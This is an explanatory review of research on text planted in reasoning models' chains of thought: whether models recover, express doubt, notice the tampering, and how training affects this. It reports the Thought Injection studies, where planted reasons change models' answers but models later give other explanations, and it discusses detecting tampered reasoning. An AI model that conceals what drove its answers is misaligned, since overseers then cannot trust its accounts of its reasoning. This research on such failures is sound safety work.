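The lack of a restated question doesn't fully explain why larger models do badly at the start. With the first paragraph in place, the five smallest models recovered in 96% of runs and the three ordinary 32-billion-parameter models in 71%. The gap was 25 points, compared with 37 without that paragraph.

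### Counting expressions of doubt

While reading the edited chains, von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often expressed doubt about the inserted text right after it. To measure this, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct label each of the next 20 sentences "yes" or "no" for whether it indicates an error or irrelevant information in the earlier reasoning. The doubt score is the share labeled "yes".

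They checked this classifier on 400 sentences that four people had also labelled. Its agreement with the majority of the four, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.84 on average. The classifier flagged 199 of the 200 doubtful sentences, but also 24 of the 200 ordinary ones.

This test was fairly easy because the doubtful sentences were machine-written variations on ten sentences from real chains, and the researchers had removed anything doubtful from the ordinary set. The kappa is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles borderline sentences, such as routine checks of a calculation, which reasoning models write often.

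In undisturbed chains, the doubt score averaged 0.153 over runs of 20 consecutive sentences taken from random positions. If the classifier wrongly flags 12% of ordinary sentences, only about 4% of the sentences in those chains express real doubt. But the error rate can't be 12% everywhere, because chains that another model had paraphrased scored only 0.068. The scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often models doubt themselves.

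In every model, doubt rose sharply right after the edit, least after a correct step and much more after unrelated, garbled or wrong text. It returned to the baseline within about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues take this as a sign that models deal with the disruption locally. The high recovery rates fit that interpretation, but a model that had settled into the planted topic would also stop expressing doubt. Some of the disruption also outlasted the doubt, since chains often more than doubled in length after an encyclopedia passage.

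To find the most common phrases, the researchers used software to group 100,000 of the doubtful sentences by meaning. The largest group, with 1,105 sentences, contains abrupt rejections like "Wait, no." The next two groups contain changes of focus, such as "Let me switch gears and focus on that" (978), and questions like "Wait, actually, is that correct?" (517). In another group, 400 sentences explicitly mention a digression ("that's a different topic"), and a group of 249 is about getting back on track.

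Two of the ten largest groups contain ordinary mathematics, such as a statement about greatest common divisors, so the classifier apparently mislabelled them. Together, the ten groups cover less than 5% of the sample. They mix reactions to all seven edits, and "is that correct?" may be mostly a response to wrong steps. Still, some of the phrases refer specifically to a problem with the topic, unlike "Wait, no".

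### Does doubt cause recovery?

Von Recum and colleagues describe doubt as a central recovery mechanism. Part of their evidence is that doubt was slightly more frequent in runs that reached the right answer. But a model that would return to its problem anyway may also be more likely to comment on the detour.

Comparing the different edits doesn't show whether doubt helps a model recover. Correct steps caused the least doubt and had the highest recovery rates, while unrelated text caused more doubt and had lower rates, but greater disruption presumably causes both more doubt and more failures.

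The paraphrased chains seem to offer better evidence. Rewriting removed many of the hedges and self-corrections, and the models carried on in the more assertive style, with a doubt score of 0.076 and lower accuracy. However, a model that doesn't normally reason at length did the rewriting, and it changed everything written so far. In seven of the nine models, the chains became 22% to 62% shorter. GPT-5.1 also judged that 7% of the maths paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones were not equivalent to the originals. Less doubt, less reasoning and lost content could each have lowered accuracy.

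Adding a single word is a much cleaner test. On the logic problems, the researchers appended "Wait" to the edited text and measured the change in majority robustness, averaged over the nine models:

| Edit | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening | +20.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| Encyclopedia passage | +3.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Correct step | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

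"Wait" helped most where the models were doing worst, after early off-topic openings, where the unaided average was at most 79.5%.

EXAONE-Deep-32B, which had recovered least often from these openings, gained the most. At 0.1, it gained an average of 10.9 points over the seven edits, or 76 points in total. EXAONE was already right in at least 90% of runs after correct steps, wrong steps and encyclopedia passages, so most of that gain must have come after off-topic openings, and one word probably corrected most of its failures.

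This is good causal evidence that an expression of doubt can bring a model back to its question. "Wait" contains no information about the question or the planted topic, so the model must already have had what it needed to return to the question. Adding the word makes the model more likely to change direction instead of carrying out the planted plan.

The models' own doubts may not cause most of their unaided recoveries. A tester could check this by preventing the model from writing "Wait" and similar phrases after the planted text, then seeing whether it recovers less often. None of the three studies did this. Doubt isn't always necessary, because Phan and colleagues found that models often corrected planted arithmetic errors without mentioning them.

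### Why "Wait" helped more in one study

Yang and colleagues tried a similar cue, ending their planted passages with "But wait, let me think again." It helped much less with unrelated text. For passages about a different problem, accuracy rose by 0.02 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models still recovered from the shortest passages less often than smaller models did.

The same cue raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 when the passage was a failed attempt at the right question or a full solution to a slightly altered one. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its undisturbed level. This suggests that the cue mainly prompts a model to check the reasoning in front of it. Checking can expose a mistake in a failed attempt, but it won't find one in sound reasoning about photosynthesis. The failures the researchers read by hand fit this account, since nearly all included some rechecking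 within the wrong problem.

A bare "Wait" is less specific than "let me think again", which suggests redoing the same work, so it may leave the model freer to question the topic. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. In the logic experiment, the model had usually written some of its own reasoning before a single foreign sentence appeared, while in the other, a long passage came first and the model had no reasoning of its own to return to.

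The scores also exaggerate the difference. If a cue raised the chance of success on every problem from 50% to 60%, the majority score would rise from 36% to 59%, but an average would rise by only 10 points, or less if it included questions the model can't solve anyway.

A tester could settle much of this by planting the same passages about a different problem with and without the model's first paragraph, and ending them with "Wait", "But wait, let me think again" or "Wait, what was the question?" If the main problem is that models don't check the topic, the last cue should work best.

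An expression of doubt can also lead a model away from its question. Li and Goyal introduced every passage with "Wait. Let me think" and didn't test the passages without it, so that phrase may have caused some of the losses they found.

Yang and colleagues also told the model, in the user's message, that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes, and asked it to look for them and re-evaluate its thinking whenever it could. Accuracy changed by between −0.05 and +0.02. This instruction came before the whole planted passage, while the cue came immediately before the model's next word. The instruction also asked for something the models were already doing. An instruction to reread the question at regular intervals might work better, since it would direct the model to check whether it was still on topic.

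### Signals inside the model

A model could also register unrelated text internally without writing anything about it. Von Recum and colleagues looked for such a difference in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They took 600 undisturbed chains, cut off at random points, and 600 chains for each kind of edit. At every layer of the network, they recorded the activations at the last token, a blank line that would normally precede a new step. They then trained a linear classifier to separate edited chains from undisturbed ones. Such a classifier computes

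s = w · r + b

where r is the list of activations and w and b are weights learned from examples. It labels a chain as edited if s is above zero. The researchers trained each classifier on 960 examples and tested it on the other 240.

Classifier accuracy rose sharply after the first attention layer, where information from earlier tokens first reaches the last one, and stayed high in later layers. So the activations differ after an edit. But a paragraph about slavery contains different words from a page of algebra, and a classifier could detect that even if the model never compared the text with the question. The early rise in accuracy is consistent with the classifier relying on these word differences. Training a classifier on word counts alone would be a useful control.

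An edit can be easy to detect in a model's activations without appearing to make the model question it. The classifiers were best at detecting paraphrased chains, with accuracy reaching 99.6% in later layers, yet paraphrasing was the only edit after which models expressed less doubt than usual.

To show that a model uses an internal difference, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did this for a related question: whether chat models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

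H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is low when the model is confident about what comes next. They found activation patterns that tracked this entropy and others that tracked how surprising the latest token had been. Both were easy to decode. Pushing the activations along the entropy patterns barely changed the model's predictions, while pushing them towards greater surprise made the model less certain.

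### Recognising its own style

Models seem to respond differently to their own writing. G. and Lindsey gave each of five chat models its own replies to 20 prompts and the other models' replies to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion, where the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

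A change of topic can have a similar effect even when the words are the model's own. Researchers prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, then began its reply with "Haggis is", an opening taken from the model's own answer to a prompt about haggis. Entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher than when the prompt had asked for haggis. The same happened with the other seven topics, which included hockey and Socrates. The model had apparently settled on a subject before it began to write, and the opening conflicted with it.

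This suggests how unrelated text could lead a model to reject it. The text surprises the model, its next predictions become less certain, and "Wait" becomes more likely. The last step is conjecture, because the experiment used ordinary chat replies instead of chains of thought and didn't test whether less certain models were more likely to change direction. In a separate test, the model's explicit reports that someone had written part of its reply depended on a different internal mechanism.

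Recognising a foreign style doesn't seem to help much with recovery, since the models that Li and Goyal tested abandoned other models' reasoning about as often as their own. Larger models also distinguished their own text more clearly in the chat experiments, yet they most often followed a short passage planted at the start of the chain.

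## Testing whether the model notices the planted text

Recovering from planted text doesn't show that a model noticed it, so testers have to measure noticing separately. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recover from an unrelated step, but models do much worse when testers ask whether someone has edited their chains of thought.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to plant the text, let the model continue, and read what it writes. A remark about the text is good evidence that the model noticed it, because nothing in the instructions prompted the remark. Models often express doubt after unrelated text, which counts as such a remark, but they usually question the reasoning rather than who wrote it.

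A tester can instead warn the model that someone may have edited its chain of thought and ask whether this happened, either while the model reasons or afterwards. A correct answer during reasoning would show that the model can catch a change in time to act on it, whereas a later one might come from rereading the chain after being asked. Either way, the warning may prompt a "yes", so the tester also has to ask about unedited chains. Cetoli points to earlier research that found a bias towards answering "yes" to questions like this.

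A model's "yes" can be weak evidence that it noticed what was planted. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as amphitheaters, directly to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The model said yes in 42% of 50 trials, compared with 20% without the added pattern. Its description suggested that it had picked up on the concept in only two of the 50 trials.

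If the tester tells the model that one step has changed and asks which one, a tendency to answer yes no longer helps. A correct answer shows that the model can tell the planted step from the others, but not that it would have noticed the change without being told.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the method. Wang and colleagues normally asked their models, in a follow-up turn with reasoning switched off, whether any of the earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the planted reasoning that argued against its preference. With the most helpful wording they tried, it flagged 95%. Letting the model reason first, or describing in detail how the planting worked, substantially improved accuracy. When warned before it replied, the model detected more planted text but also wrongly flagged more of its own.

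### Hits and false alarms

Verdicts on edited and untouched chains give two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of edited chains that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of untouched chains that it flags. If half the chains are edited, the model's accuracy is

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

A model that always says "no" has no hits and no false alarms, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that always says "yes". A model that flags 40% of the edited chains and 5% of the untouched ones scores (0.40 + 0.95) / 2 = 67.5%. When a test has more chains of one kind than the other, the same formula gives the balanced accuracy.

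A model with 80% hits and 45% false alarms would also score 67.5%, but it would be useful for very different things than the first model. In a balanced test, 89% of the first model's flags are right, compared with 64% of the second's. If only one chain in 100 contained an edit, those shares would fall to 7% and 2%.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes:

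d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first model has a d′ of 1.39 and the second 0.97, so the first model, which is more cautious, is better at telling edited chains from untouched ones, even though both have the same accuracy.

The results of Wang and colleagues show why testers need both rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of only 67.6% on planted reasoning, but it never disowned its own text, so its claims that a passage was foreign were reliable. By contrast, on transcripts of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. A tester who had asked only about planted transcripts would have concluded that its detection was almost perfect.

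The false-alarm rate is sometimes hard to measure. When researchers planted turns in which an AI agent had taken harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. The researchers couldn't easily get the model to produce comparable transcripts itself, so it isn't clear how often it recognised that the turns weren't its own and how often it refused to accept responsibility for bad behaviour.

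Small tests add a further problem. For a model that is only guessing, the 95% margin of error on n questions is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is about 7 percentage points for 200 questions and 18 for 30. A model therefore has to score at least 57% on 200 questions, or 70% on 30, before its result is significantly better than chance. The model with 40% hits and 5% false alarms would easily pass on 200 questions, but on 30 it would fall short slightly more than half the time.

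### One sentence about the Amazon rainforest

Napa and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind on real chains of thought. They tested gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 200 questions from the multi-subject MMLU-Pro, and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They altered a random half of the chains, and each model gave one verdict per question.

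In one version of the test, the model received its own finished chain and stated in its response whether anyone had modified it. The researchers had inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest at a random point, deleted the second half of the chain, or replaced the whole chain with another model's work on the same problem. The models did modestly better than chance, but the difference was often not statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, most of them couldn't reliably tell that half of their chain was missing.

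Accuracy tended to be higher for the rainforest sentence than for the other changes, and higher on AIME than on the other two question sets. The AIME scores are the least certain, though, because AIME has only 30 problems. About two of the 36 combinations of model, question set and change should look significant by chance alone.

In another version, the researchers altered only the first half of the chain, then had the model finish it and told it to point out anything that looked modified as it went. Accuracy was mostly similar or lower. Napa and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well inside a chain than in a response. However, their scoring program read only the verdict in the response, so this version doesn't show whether the model noticed the changes while it was reasoning. To find out, a tester would have to count the model's remarks in the chain itself.

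The models did much better when the researchers told them that someone had inserted a step and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% (gpt-oss-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B) of chains. In a chain of 50 steps, a random guess would be right 2% of the time. When the researchers had deleted or paraphrased a step instead, every model's success rate was in the low single digits.

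The model can often find the planted sentence and still be unsure whether anyone has edited its chain. Finding the sentence only requires picking the step that fits worst, and the model knows from the start that there is something to find. Without that guarantee, it can conclude that somebody else put the sentence there only if it decides that it wouldn't have written the sentence itself, and reasoning models do sometimes wander off topic.

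Every model's accuracy fell below chance when the planted step was relevant but out of place. Missing the step would not explain this by itself, because a model that never noticed it and never raised a false alarm would score 50%. To score 40%, a model would have to flag untouched chains at least 20 percentage points more often than edited ones, unless the scoring program counted missing verdicts as errors. The published accuracy figures combine hits and false alarms, so they can't show which of these happened.

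Models showed no clear advantage on their own chains, but the samples were fairly small. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on other models' chains, but no model showed a significant difference. With 200 questions in each condition, the test could have missed an advantage of up to about 10 points. The instructions also told the models that another model had written the chain, which may have made them more suspicious.

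When the models detected a change, they seem to have relied on irregularities that any careful reader could find. Kimi K2.5 detected a missing step because the chain discussed answer options A to I but skipped H. It identified a paraphrased step because that step broke the "This means" pattern used for the other options. Qwen3-235B detected a replaced chain because the chain's option letters didn't match those in the question.

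Without a warning, accuracy stayed at chance, and the models did not comment on chains that the researchers had cut in half or replaced. This does not necessarily conflict with the "Wait, hold on" that followed the paragraph about slavery, because neither change puts anything off-topic in the chain, and these models had finished reasoning and only had to write a response.

An earlier blog post by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, reached a similar conclusion. According to Napa and colleagues, they edited the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on problems from MATH-500, and the models rarely flagged the edits. The models were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. A stray fact about the rainforest does neither, which may be one reason models don't mention it. The later study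 covers more models, subjects and kinds of edit, and adds a comparison between a model's own chains and those of other models.

### Tests on visible answers

Most of the other evidence comes from text that researchers planted in a model's visible answer, which is easier to arrange.

Cetoli's test replaced every "the" in a model's answer with a random noun, and a panel of three language models judged the replies. Depending on the model being tested, it remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of its replies. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the word, and 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. A reply could fall into several of these groups. Two DeepSeek distillations were among the four models that remarked on the word most often, but the other two had no reasoning mode, so a model doesn't need training in long reasoning to remark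 on the word.

The method may have made the swaps harder to report, because it also swapped words in whatever the model wrote about them. When the model tried to explain the problem in one reply, the text came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." Even the rare replies that the panel credited with recognising a substitution can be doubtful. In one, the model listed "Hammock" as a day of the week, then wrote that it should be replaced with Sunday, which corrects the list but doesn't show that the model knew someone had changed it.

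Wang and colleagues found that models' judgments about authorship depended heavily on surface cues. Models detected planted text less often when it imitated the style of their own replies. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own software transcripts from others' fairly well but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not vary this much with the type of material.

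Lindsey found evidence that models also use something other than surface cues to notice planted text. The researchers showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically called it an accident. In other trials, they added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude then more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

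Controls make general confusion an unlikely explanation for this result. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding a random concept did not have the same effect as adding the concept that matched the planted word. Adding the matching concept after the planted word, while the model read the follow-up question, didn't work either. The model therefore seems to use some record of what it was about to say before the planted word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other Claude models.

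A chain of thought leaves a similar record because the model computes what it expects to write next before the tester's text arrives. We don't know whether models use this record to judge a planted paragraph. The model's expectation is less specific than when a tester forces a one-word reply, because a chain of thought could continue in many reasonable ways. Developers also train Claude to resist users who put words in its mouth, but this training may apply mainly to visible replies.

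The rates are unlikely to transfer to text planted in a reasoning model's actual chain of thought. Wang and colleagues measured Claude with an imitation chain and its actual reasoning mode switched off. Cetoli's models had at most 256 tokens to react, much less than a reasoning model usually writes. The effects of the tester's wording and the passage's style are more likely to transfer, because a model can see both just as well when the passage is in its chain.

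### When planted reasoning changes the answer

A model that acts on planted text has processed it, so researchers can test whether it mentions the text when explaining what it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They used 50 questions that each asked for a list in which one item almost always appeared. For example, lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always included Albert Einstein.

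At the start of the chain of thought, they planted a reason to leave that item out. The extreme version declared a hatred of humans. The plausible version gave a milder reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. After the model had answered, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned the item. They ran each question 100 times per condition:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
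|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the item, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Listed the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Listed the item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The planted reasons usually changed the models' answers, but the models mostly gave other explanations afterwards, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. A model's later account of its reasoning can therefore omit a passage that changed its answer. The planted text was relevant to the question, so the results don't show how often models would follow an unrelated passage.

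The disclosure rates cover all 100 runs of each question, including those in which the model ignored the planted reason and listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 43.6% of runs with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the remaining runs, it disclosed the reason in up to 63% of them. Excluding the runs in which the model listed the item barely changes the low rates for extreme reasons.

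Hao and colleagues also ran a control in which the planted reason was obviously true, for example that Isaac Newton lived too early to be on the list. All three models gave this reason at least 95% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure can detect disclosure. But a model asked about Newton would probably mention the dates even if it couldn't see its earlier chain of thought, which some chat templates remove when a new turn begins. The runs in which a model repeated a peculiar planted reason, as Qwen3-235B often did, are better evidence that the chain was still visible.

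The main difficulty in using these results to test for noticing is the definition of disclosure. To count, a reply had to state the planted reason and attribute it to the model's own decision. A reply saying that someone else must have put the sentence in the model's chain of thought would have counted as non-disclosure, even though it would be the clearest sign of noticing. The figures therefore measure how often models acknowledge the reason as their own, and measuring how often they say it isn't theirs would require a separate count.

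In a smaller comparison, the models attributed the same text to different sources depending on where it appeared. They attributed a reason in the user's message to the user, and one in the system message to "the assistant's think section". When the reason was in the chain of thought, they wrote as though the decision were their own. This is consistent with models inferring authorship largely from position, and it suggests that they are initially more likely to accept planted text than a search result or a user's remark.

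### Why silence is weak evidence

Qwen3-235B disclosed planted reasons four times as often when they were plausible as when they were extreme and offensive. The model could evidently report text planted in its chain of thought, but a tester who used only the extreme reasons might have concluded that it hadn't noticed them.

Models can leave a change unmentioned even when they can detect it, and the clearest demonstration comes from ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing chats and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had tampered with a given turn. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.80. This means it had an 80% chance of rating a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one, compared with 50% for guessing. Several others were also well above chance. When asked only to continue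 the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

A model usually has no reason to comment on a strange sentence, since doing so doesn't help answer the user's question. In Cetoli's test, Microsoft's Phi-4 flagged the odd word in 1% of replies but still gave the right answer in 48%, as often as any other model. It could evidently recover from a swapped word without commenting on it.

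A model's activations also provide some evidence. Hao and colleagues measured how far Qwen3-8B's activations pointed in a direction associated with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Just before the model began to explain a missing item, the average was −0.29 in runs where it went on to disclose the extreme reason and +0.25 in runs where it didn't. However, with a disclosure rate of 1.0%, the first average is based on only about 50 runs, and a tendency to please the user is not the same as knowledge of the planted text.

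If the model doesn't mention the planted text during a run, a tester can save the run and ask the model, in a copy of it, whether any text was planted. The tester then does the same with untouched runs. If the model says yes more often for the planted runs, the information was available to it. But the question may have prompted it to reread its chain of thought and notice the passage for the first time. To show that the model noticed earlier, researchers would need to find a sign of this in its activations before the question and show that changing those activations changes its answer, as Lindsey did for single words.

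## How training changes recovery

Two kinds of training help explain why models of the same size recover at such different rates.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on written solutions, often from a stronger "teacher" model. It raises the probability of each token in the solution, given everything before it. If the teacher made a mistake and then corrected it, the student learns to reproduce both the mistake and the correction.

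In reinforcement learning, the reward typically depends only on the final answer. Li and Goyal used a version called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each attempt gets a score of

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 12 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A detour doesn't lower an attempt's score if the model still reaches the right answer. If all 16 attempts are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

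### What students pick up from their teachers

Li and Goyal compared teachers by training small Qwen2.5 models on maths solutions generated by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three teachers have similar benchmark scores, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers from passages about a different problem far less often than the other two. The training data included only solutions that reached the right answer.

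The students of AM-Thinking-32B still recovered less often than the other students, though their ordinary maths scores were about the same. The gap in recovery was statistically significant after step 300 of training for the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at every step measured for those with 7 billion.

Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, since the answers were all correct. They don't identify which part of the style is responsible. One candidate is how often a teacher goes back to the question. A tester could count the sentences that do this in the three sets of solutions, delete them from QwQ's, and see whether students trained on the edited set recover less often.

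Students don't simply copy their teacher's recovery rate, though. OpenThinker3-1.5B recovers considerably more often than QwQ-32B, its own teacher.

The number of training examples also matters. LIMO-32B, which had the worst recovery rate, was trained on only 817 carefully selected solutions. Li and Goyal therefore trained 3-billion-parameter models on four sets: about 8,000 ordinary solutions, those solutions plus the LIMO examples, the LIMO examples alone, and 600 hard problems with long solutions.

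For models trained on the two small sets, recoverability varied widely between checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), even when the checkpoints had similar benchmark scores. These models weren't always worse at recovering than those trained on the larger sets, whose recoverability hardly varied. The LIMO examples didn't cause this variation when they were part of a larger set, so the problem seems to be the small number of examples. LIMO-32B's low score may partly reflect which checkpoint its developers happened to release.

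### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Once more imitation had stopped helping the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students of AM-Thinking-32B, Li and Goyal trained them with GRPO on maths problems. Recoverability rose by between 15.3 and 28.9 points, and benchmark scores by between 5.4 and 7.6. This closed the gap with the students of the other two teachers.

Their explanation is that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning exposes it to failed attempts and rewards recovery. They did not test this, and there are reasons to think it is too simple.

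A teacher model's successful solutions often include wrong turns that it corrected, so imitating them can also teach a model to recover. OpenThinker3-1.5B recovers very well without any reinforcement learning of its own. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) builds training examples from the openings of failed attempts to teach a model to get from a mistake to a correct solution, also without reinforcement learning.

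It is also unclear why training on maths problems would teach a model to stop working on the wrong question. A model solving a polynomial problem often makes algebra mistakes but rarely drifts to an unrelated topic such as photosynthesis, so whatever it learns from its mistakes would have to carry over to a very different kind of error.

The most direct evidence against the explanation comes from *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. The study gave several versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation the first 30% of a wrong or a right attempt at the same question:

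| Training added to the base model | Accuracy with no opening | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, easy problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from wrong openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The base model solved the medium problems about half the time, so training on them must have produced many failed attempts. The trained model still lost 16.9 points after a wrong opening, compared with 12.0 for the base model, so failed attempts during training were evidently not enough to improve recovery. The comparison is imperfect because each model continued from its own wrong attempts, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

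Released models trained with reinforcement learning vary in how often they recover. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B recover much more often than the model they started from, but Qwen3-32B is slightly below average. AM-Thinking-32B is one of the two worst, even though it had reinforcement learning on 54,000 maths and coding questions after its imitation training. Nobody has published recovery rates for Qwen3-32B or AM-Thinking-32B before their reinforcement learning, so it may have helped them too.

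A better test would collect correct attempts from a student of AM-Thinking-32B and train copies of the student to imitate them. One copy would train on attempts that include a corrected wrong turn, and another on the same amount of text from attempts that went straight to the answer. If the benefit comes from practice at recovering, only the first copy should improve much. If both improve equally, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as training on the model's own writing. Comparing these copies with a third, trained with GRPO as usual, would show how much of the original gain the imitation training accounts for.

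### Training recovery directly

Several groups have designed training specifically to teach recovery. None of the methods below was tested on coherent text about an unrelated subject, so Li and Goyal's results with ordinary reinforcement learning are still the best evidence that training can help models recover from such text.

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate correct actions, without using a reward. The model builds a solution from numbered steps, and at each point it can add a step, finish, or backtrack to an earlier step and give a reason. During training, a program checks the steps the model tries. When a branch fails, the program turns it into an example whose correct continuation is to backtrack to the step where the branch began.

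In the clearest test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find its way through a hidden network, seeing only the moves available from its current position. It solved 3.8% of the puzzles after training on successful paths alone, and 76.5% when the training data also included failed branches. Adding failed branches also raised success on small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty from 65% to 82%, and on a block-stacking task from 29% to 50%.

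When this model backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch from its input. That would be very useful against planted text, which in an ordinary chain of thought stays in the input even after the model rejects it. But the model first has to decide to backtrack. In the hidden network, a dead end or a forbidden point clearly signals when to do so, but a planted passage of sound reasoning about photosynthesis never reaches a dead end. Choosing where to return isn't enough either, since on Sudoku, more training on failed branches made the model better at that choice but usually lowered its solve rate.

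The other methods use reinforcement learning and start the model partway into flawed reasoning. In failure-prefix conditioning, the last row of the table above, the model is given a question it nearly always solves, followed by the start of one of its rare wrong attempts. The researchers cut the attempt where about half the continuations would still succeed, because the model learns most from GRPO when rewards vary. Only a right final answer earns a reward, so for a success rate p the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at 95% and 0.5 at 50%. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same questions.

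Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, took wrong openings from a weaker model instead. Again, only the right final answer earns a reward, and training ignores the planted tokens so that the model doesn't learn to write them. The share of the wrong attempt that the model sees, ρ, changes with the share of continuations that succeed, a:

new ρ = ρ + 0.2 × (a − 0.75)

If every continuation succeeds, the model gets another 5% of the wrong attempt next time, and if half succeed, it gets 5% less. The researchers capped ρ at one half.

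After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO. The benchmarks included no planted text, so the gain is mainly evidence of better problem-solving. Recovery also improved during training. Openings from the weaker model lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on average over the run, but by only 3.9 points towards the end.

Xu and colleagues came closest to training on unrelated text when they trained a version on openings made of random tokens. That version averaged 40.5%, only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. Random tokens give a model no line of thought to follow, and they lowered accuracy by just 1.9 points during training, so the model had little to recover from. Openings from different problems would be much harder to recover from, and the same procedure could use them without other changes.

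A smaller experiment in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad et al., 2025) planted a single mistaken step at the start of the chain of thought. Qwen3-4B solved 24% of problems after reinforcement learning that included such mistakes, 19% after training on clean problems, and 20% with no extra training. With only 100 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Without a planted mistake, both trained versions solved 41%.

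### The risk of rejecting useful text

A model that learns to reject text in its chain of thought may also reject text that would help it. The table above shows some of this effect. The model trained on wrong openings gained 12.1 points from a right opening, while the base model gained 20.0.

The trained model's final accuracy was 4.8 points lower than the base model's after a correct opening and 8.6 points higher after a wrong one. On these figures, the training raises overall accuracy if more than about 36% of openings are wrong. A model that mostly reads accurate search results might therefore do better without the training, if the effect carries over to search results at all.

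Models already make poor use of correct partial solutions placed in their chain of thought. Li and Goyal tested this ability, which they call *guidability*, by choosing problems that a model solved at most once in eight tries and starting its chain of thought with 20% to 80% of a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. On maths problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model averaged more than 9.2%, and the best solved only 14.2% even when given 80% of the solution.

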